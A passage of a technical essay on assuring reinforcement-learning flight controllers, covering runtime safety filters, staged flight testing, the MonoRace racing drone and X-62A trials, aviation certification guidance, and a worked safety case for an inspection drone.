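A filter can instead estimate the model's error in flight. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, add an observer that compares the aircraft's measured rotation with the model's prediction. Once its start-up error has died away, the remaining error satisfies

$$\text{estimation error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{fastest change in the disturbance}}{\text{observer gain}}$$

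The filter adds this error bound to its safety margin. If the disturbance can change by at most 2 units per second and the gain is 10 per second, the error is at most 0.2 units. The designer still has to assume a maximum rate of change, and sudden damage could make the disturbance change faster than that.

In their simulated flight, the filter also conflicted with the learned part of the controller. The learned part compensates for model errors, and it counteracted the filter's interventions as if they were errors too. Its internal settings grew until they reached their limits. Raguse and colleagues prevented this by subtracting the effect of each intervention from the error that the learned part corrects.

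Detecting a problem late has similar effects to using a wrong model. The altitude example assumes that lift reaches 2.5 times the aircraft's weight within a single time step. If the sensors, computer and elevator together take 0.3 s to respond, the aircraft loses another 0.8 m of altitude before the recovery starts. Barriers designed for continuous time need especially frequent checks. Squires and colleagues cite an aircraft simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions.

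Sometimes no safe command is left, because the aircraft may start outside the safe set or a gust may push it out. The smallest-correction problem then has no solution, so the software needs a defined response. Beirami and Islam choose the least bad throttle setting. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which concerns other kinds of robots, uses a learned fallback policy when its search finds no acceptable correction. Both are reasonable ways to limit the damage, but neither comes with a proof that the vehicle recovers.

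Constraints can also conflict. With the aircraft data from Squires and colleagues, a recovery from a 10° descent at 20 m/s needs 1.3 N of thrust to hold its speed, while a recovery from a 12° descent would need −1.1 N. Their model has no reverse thrust, so the aircraft would exceed its speed limit to avoid losing too much altitude. Squires and colleagues avoid such conflicts by proving that a single manoeuvre satisfies all five conditions. Raguse and colleagues have five limits and three control surfaces, but they state the conditions for each limit separately and don't show whether one command can always satisfy them all.

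A filter can prevent a good policy from completing its task. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking tests, policies trained with penalties docked in 80% of runs without a filter, but in only 3% with a smallest-correction filter that simulated its backup. The filter intervened at every step.

### What the reviewer must verify

Under runtime assurance, the closed-loop proof has to cover the monitor, the substituted commands and the aircraft. It must show that *S* contains no violation and that the monitor can keep the aircraft within *S* from every state in it, given the stated wind, sensor errors and delays. This is usually easier than a proof about the policy, because a pull-up manoeuvre has a short formula, while a network has thousands of weights. It is no longer easier if the barrier function or the backup is a neural network without a proof.

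The proof must hold for every command the policy could issue. A tester can therefore replace the policy with random or deliberately harmful commands, much as Tsai and colleagues replaced their network's choices of controller. The software also needs checks that it always finishes within the control period, responds correctly when the optimiser fails, and doesn't start a cycle of interventions when it switches back to the policy. If the monitor and the policy share an altimeter, a single fault can give both the wrong altitude.

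The reviewer also has to return to the list of hazards. A perfect altitude monitor does nothing about other aircraft or a weak battery.

The policy still matters, because it determines how often the aircraft relies on the monitor. Suppose the monitor fails once in a million interventions. It would then fail about once in 10,000 flight hours with a policy that needs 100 interventions an hour, but about once in a billion flight hours with a policy that needs one every 1,000 hours. A developer should therefore report the intervention rate and the results of simulated flights with the monitor switched off, as well as the violation rate with it on.

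## Flight tests and what aviation authorities require

A simulated failure rate and a closed-loop proof both describe a model of the aircraft. Flight tests check whether the real aircraft behaves like that model. Aviation authorities then decide what evidence they will accept, and for which functions.

### How the real aircraft differs from its model

Simulators usually compute thrust and drag from short formulas, which may be accurate for slow flight but not for fast flight. After collecting data at higher speeds, Bahnam and colleagues had to extend the model of their racing drone, MonoRace, to include drag that grows with the square of speed and thrust that depends on how the air meets the propellers. Their formulas still leave out the disturbed air near a wall or the ground.

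Delay matters more at higher speeds. In their simulator, Bahnam and colleagues assumed that each camera image arrives 17 milliseconds late. At MonoRace's top speed of 28 m/s, the drone travels 48 cm in that time. Their software therefore matches each image with the motion measurements from the moment the camera took it, which cut the position error in simulation from 29 cm to 10 cm.

Sensors also shift and wear. MonoRace's camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle could change after any impact or repair. A 2° error in that angle moves the apparent position of a gate 10 m away by 35 cm. Chipped propellers and worn bearings add vibration, which disturbs the sensors as well as the thrust.

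As a drone's battery drains during a flight, its voltage drops and the propellers' top speed falls. Thrust varies with the square of propeller speed, so a 10% loss of top speed reduces maximum thrust by 19%. If a drone can produce twice its weight in thrust on a full battery, half of that thrust holds it up and the other half can stop a descent. The 19% reduction lowers the spare thrust from 1 times the drone's weight to 0.62 times, and stopping the same descent then takes 61% more height.

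A correct proof no longer applies once any of these effects exceeds what the proof assumes. For example, the proof for Tsai and colleagues' certified controllers does not cover delayed measurements.

### From the simulator to open flight

Developers usually add the real world in stages, so that they discover each difference where it can do the least damage.

| Stage | What it adds | What should stop progress |
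|---|---|---|
| Simulation | thousands of varied flights | an avoidable violation within the operating conditions, or a failure-rate bound above the agreed limit |
| Hardware in the loop | the real flight computer, with simulated sensor signals | late commands, commands that differ from those of the trained network, or more delay than the proof allows |
| Tethered or netted flight | real motors, sensors, air and vibration | hot motors, oscillation, forces outside the range covered in training, or an unexplained intervention by the monitor |
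| Open flight | weather, satellite navigation, radio interference and full missions | any violation, a failed takeover, or conditions outside the stated limits |

Each stage of testing can miss some problems. Hardware-in-the-loop tests measure timing well, but their motors are simulated, so they would probably have missed the overheating that Mysore and colleagues found with the Neuroflight policy. A tether pulls on the drone and may steady it, so a policy that hovers well on a tether can still be unstable without one. A drone inside a net can move freely, but an indoor hall has no gusts, so flights there don't show how the policy handles them.

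Test pilots normally start with a hover, then move to higher speeds, stronger wind and lower battery charge. At each step they compare the measured motion with the simulator's prediction. A flight can end safely and still reveal a problem, for instance if the drone needed 90% of its maximum thrust where the simulator predicted 60%.

After changing the aircraft, a developer should return to the earliest test stage that the change could affect. A retrained network has to start again in simulation, while new propellers may need only another round of flights inside a net. Bahnam and colleagues followed a similar rule at their competition. After a crash or repair, they first flew the course with one of their safer networks and used the images from that flight to recalculate the camera's angles.

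### MonoRace: results and crashes

MonoRace competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, in a hall 100 m long and 30 m wide. The course had 11 gates with openings of 1.5 m, and the drones had to complete two laps using one camera and their motion sensors. MonoRace won the time trial for AI teams, a drag race and a knockout tournament against human champions.

MonoRace's official times in the first two knockout rounds were 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The results list no completion time for any of its three human opponents in those heats, or for MonoRace in the final. A racing drone can therefore win without completing its flight, so victories are poor evidence of reliability.

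The reward, with its penalties grouped together, is

$$r=\lambda_{\text{prog}}\min(\Delta d,\ v_{\max}\Delta t)+\lambda_{\text{gate}}\,g-p$$

Here Δ*d* is the progress towards the next gate in one time step Δ*t*, and *g* is 1 when the drone passes a gate. The penalty *p* covers fast rotation, off-centre passes, pointing the camera more than 60° away from the gate, harsh or low motor commands, and crashes. A crash subtracts 10 points. In most of the six competition networks, a metre of progress adds 1 point, so the crash penalty equals the progress reward for half a second of flight towards the gate at 20 m/s. A crash also ends the episode, so the drone loses any later rewards.

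The team could also make a policy more cautious with the cap $v_{\max}$, the speed towards a gate above which flying faster earned no extra progress reward. They set it to 10 m/s for the two slowest networks. The cap removes part of the incentive to take risks, whereas a larger crash penalty has to outweigh that incentive.

In the multi-drone race, MonoRace took off first, caught up with slower drones and flew into one of them. It finished third. The reward has no term for other drones, but adding a penalty alone would not have helped, because none of the network's 24 inputs describes other drones.

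Bahnam and colleagues prepared the networks for the real drone mainly through domain randomisation, or training on many slightly different simulated drones. For each episode, they drew 30 physical constants at random, most from ranges of 40–50% on either side of the measured value. They used narrower ranges for several of the fastest network's constants, including 15% for the propellers' top speed. They also trained with gate openings of only 40–55 cm, which left about half a metre on each side of a real gate to cover the drone's width and errors in its position.

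On the fastest lap, the measured forces differed from the basic model by more than 30% at times, and the drone still finished. The crash record is less flattering:

| Flights | Number | Completed | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable network | 43 | 38 | mostly development or hardware faults |
| Time-trial winner, relying on the accelerometer | 4 | 2 | accelerometer overload |
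| Time-trial winner, with a correction for overload | 3 | 3 | none |
| Flights with camera interference | 10 | 8 | camera failure; 75% of images corrupted |
| Simulation, each network | 100 | about 90 | changes to the drone's physical constants |

The most reliable network completed 88% of its real flights, close to the simulated figure, but the failures had different causes. The simulator varied the drone's physics and gave the network an accurate position, whereas Bahnam and colleagues attribute some of the real crashes to errors in the position estimate. Similar failure rates in simulation and in flight are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is realistic unless the causes of failure also match.

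With five failures in 43 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 23%, at 95% confidence. An engineer who wants to improve the network can reasonably set hardware faults aside, but an operator has to count them because a loose cable can bring the drone down as easily as a bad command.

The accelerometer could measure up to 16 times the acceleration of gravity, and the propellers produced only about 7. It failed when vibration and noise pushed the readings past its limit. The readings became wildly wrong, and the software lost track of the drone's position. The team corrected this by having the software compare each reading with the acceleration predicted by the drone model and use the prediction if the two differ by more than 22 m/s².

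All three flights with this correction succeeded, but that is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. The correction also relies on the same equations as the simulator. If a broken propeller made the drone accelerate in a way they did not predict, the software could discard a correct reading and keep a wrong prediction.

### The X-62A fighter tests

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. According to DARPA, the US defence research agency, machine-learning agents flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other.

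Over those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the flights did not all test the same controller. Even 21 clean flights of one fixed version would be compatible with a failure rate of 13%. The tests are better evidence for the whole arrangement of a learned agent, a gradual increase in difficulty and a trained pilot ready to take over. An unmanned aircraft must replace that pilot with a monitor or a remote operator, whose radio link adds delay and can fail.

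### Approved automation and learned policies

Aircraft already carry automation that gives instructions in emergencies, but its approval doesn't extend to learned policies. One example is TCAS, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The United States requires it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a take-off weight above 15,000 kg. Katz and colleagues describe both TCAS and its table-based successor, ACAS X, as accepted international standards.

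| System | Source of its commands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | hand-written rules | mandatory on larger airliners |
| ACAS X | table computed from a model | accepted international standard |
| Collins cruise-level adviser | neural network trained on data | the FAA has agreed how to show compliance |
| X-62A agents | machine learning | experimental flights with safety pilots |
| MonoRace | reinforcement learning | races in a closed hall |

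Hand-written rules can also be hard to predict. Katz and colleagues note that even small changes to TCAS can affect collision risk and alert rates in unexpected ways, so each change needs extensive analysis. The advantage of TCAS is that a reviewer can read the rule behind each piece of advice.

Of the five systems, the Collins system is the closest to being an approved neural network in a cockpit. It suggests efficient cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion. Collins Aerospace and the FAA chose it as a trial because a bad suggestion would do little harm. Even with an agreed method of showing compliance, the developer still has to produce the evidence.

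### What the guidance covers

Aviation authorities grade functions by the harm a failure could cause, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers must provide more evidence at levels where a failure could cause more harm.

No authority or standards body has yet finished a route to certification for reinforcement learning. The most detailed standard for machine learning in aircraft is *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a joint draft by SAE International and EUROCAE. According to their 2025 presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stay fixed after training. Developers can't use it for functions above level C. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

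The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in its proposals and draft guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning and exclude levels A and B. EASA's November 2025 proposal for AI rules covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning, as well as operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

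| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | SAE and EUROCAE consult on their draft and aim to publish in June 2026 |
| November 2025 | EASA proposes detailed rules for trustworthy AI, without reinforcement learning |
| June 2026 | EASA publishes draft guidance that includes reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August |
| December 2026 | the SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft, with a new target of 31 December |
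| June 2027 | planned EUROCAE report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning |

The last two dates come from EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, which may help to explain the delay.

The FAA decides case by case. A developer proposes a specific system, and the developer and the FAA agree in writing on what evidence will be enough. The FAA's roadmap (August 2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before flight, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will go to learned AI, which includes reinforcement learning policies that the developer freezes after training. But the FAA has no detailed certification rules for such policies, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning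 for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

These limits apply differently to two kinds of network that earlier sections treated together. The joint draft covers the training method of the ACAS Xu networks, which learned by supervised training to reproduce a table, but it probably doesn't cover their function. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision advisory could lead to a catastrophe, which suggests a level above C. A drone policy whose failure would have modest consequences may have a low enough level, but the draft doesn't cover its training method.

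A developer might try to get around the restriction on training methods by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the first. This would satisfy the restriction's wording but not its purpose. The ACAS Xu table defines what the network should output, and engineers can check the table separately. A reinforcement learning policy offers no such reference, so the copy would reproduce any unsafe commands.

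### What replaces line-by-line traceability

In conventional avionics, a reviewer can trace every safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and every line back to a requirement. Tests must also exercise all the code. Neither check works for a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test input can exercise every neuron, which gives 100% coverage.

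EASA's replacement is "learning assurance". The developer documents how each version of a network was produced, from data collection through training to the file installed in the aircraft. Tests on separate data must show that the network performs well on new inputs, with a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on them than on the training data. The developer must also show that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded its behaviour.

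The FAA places more emphasis on the finished network and is concerned that the joint draft concentrates on the development process. The FAA expects requirements and evidence for six characteristics: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data.

Several of these are awkward for reinforcement learning. Precision, for example, measures how closely the output matches the expected output in the data, and a drone policy has no list of correct motor commands. A developer would have to offer substitutes:

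| Evidence for supervised learning | Possible counterpart for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Origin and quality of the training data | Version and accuracy of the simulator, range of starting conditions, exact reward |
| Match with the expected outputs | Rate at which whole flights violate the requirements |
| Complete coverage of valid inputs | Coverage of the operating conditions and of the states the policy leads the aircraft into |
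| Record of the training run | The same, with random seeds and any earlier policy used as a starting point |

The last row matters in practice because Bahnam and colleagues produced their fastest network by retraining the one that won the time trial. The faster network's record therefore has to include both training runs. The exact reward matters too. For example, the interceptor paper by van Hamersveld and colleagues gives two conflicting stall constants.

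Runtime protection can restore some of the lost traceability. If a monitor enforces an altitude floor, a reviewer can trace that requirement to the monitor's code. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets provide similar traceability for collision advisories because the original table serves as the specification.

### Which failure rates apply

Long-standing guidance for large airliners allows a major failure at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. These targets apply to failures of whole systems. Conventional software has no failure rate in this scheme, because a software error is always present and appears whenever the right conditions arise. Authorities instead specify how rigorously the software must be developed.

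The joint draft keeps this approach, with some tension between two ways of judging a network. In one presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. A policy that violates a requirement in one flight out of 10,000 fits the second description better. Its developer therefore has to include that rate in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft and show what happens when the policy violates the requirement.

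The available flight data are far too limited to support even the least strict of the three targets, one failure in 100,000 hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. MonoRace's most reliable network made 43 flights of about 23 seconds each, or roughly 16 minutes in total.

Safety targets for new kinds of aircraft are less settled. The FAA planned to publish safety levels by the end of 2025 for winged electric aircraft that take off vertically, but postponed the policy to mid-2026, The Air Current reported. For small drones, authorities often approve the operation instead of certifying the aircraft, so where and how the drone flies matters as much as its software. EASA expects its AI rules to maintain the current level of safety, so learned controllers would not be held to a lower standard.

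### A safety case for a small inspection drone

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants a 2 kg quadcopter to photograph the wall of a storage tank. The numbers in this example are invented. A learned policy proposes velocities, a conventional controller drives the motors, and a monitor brakes the drone before it gets too close to the wall. The drone flies at up to 2 m/s and 30 m high, in wind of up to 8 m/s. There are no other aircraft, and nobody may come within 30 m of the flight area.

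The drone must stay at least 1 m from the wall. The monitor therefore has to start braking at a measured distance of

$$d=1+vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}+e+w$$

where *v* is the speed towards the wall, *t* the total delay, *a* the braking deceleration, *e* the largest position error and *w* the allowance for gusts. With a delay of 0.15 s, braking at 3 m/s², and 0.3 m each for position error and gusts, the monitor must brake at 2.57 m when the drone approaches at 2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the distance is 1.72 m, so the drone can still take close photographs if it moves slowly.

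If a software update raised the delay to 0.4 s and worn propellers reduced the braking to 2 m/s², a drone that starts braking 2.57 m from the wall could stop 17 cm from it. The formula would still be correct, but its delay and braking values would be out of date.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards of this job | hazard list drawn up at the site with the operator | nothing unlisted is present, such as a thin cable beside the tank |
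| The policy breaks a requirement in at most 0.01% of flights, before any correction | 30,000 new simulated flights without a violation, at 95% confidence | the simulator includes the turbulence near the tank and a realistic mix of winds |
| The monitor keeps the drone 1 m from the wall whatever the policy commands | proof of the braking rule; simulated flights with random and harmful commands | delay, braking and position error stay within their limits |
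| The flight computer runs the tested software on time | hardware-in-the-loop tests, including the longest delay measured | nobody updates the software or adds a task without repeating the tests |
| The real drone behaves like the simulated one | netted flights at low battery and with worn propellers; 60 open flights without a violation | later drones and repairs match the ones tested |
| A crash injures nobody | 30 m exclusion zone; separate radio switch that cuts the motors | the zone stays empty and the switch works |
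| The operator notices when the drone gets worse | log of braking distances and monitor interventions, with limits that ground the drone | someone reads the log before the next flight |

The 60 open flights can only support a claim that the failure rate is below 4.9%. Their main purpose is to check the simulator and the monitor's inputs, so the measured delays, forces and braking distances matter more than the number of successes.

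The exclusion zone is based on how far a drone can travel sideways as it falls. A drone whose motors stop at 30 m falls for about 2.5 seconds. Even if its own speed and the full wind speed added up to 10 m/s throughout the fall, it would land within 25 m. If the motors keep running after the software fails, the drone can fly much farther, so the company needs a switch that doesn't depend on the flight computer.

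EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, how they will detect declining performance after the system enters service. The last row answers that question. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The drone covers 4 m in two seconds, so a supervisor who takes that long to notice a problem can't prevent a collision with the wall, but may still be able to cut the motors before the drone leaves the site.

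A reviewer should also look for any single fault that would invalidate several claims. Suppose the policy flies toward the wall in one flight out of 10,000 and the monitor fails in one out of 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide in one flight out of 10 million. But if both programs use the same position estimate, and it is off by several metres in one flight out of 20,000, that fault alone could cause a collision 500 times as often. The company could give the monitor its own laser rangefinder, but would then have to repeat the tests of delay, braking and position error with the new sensor.
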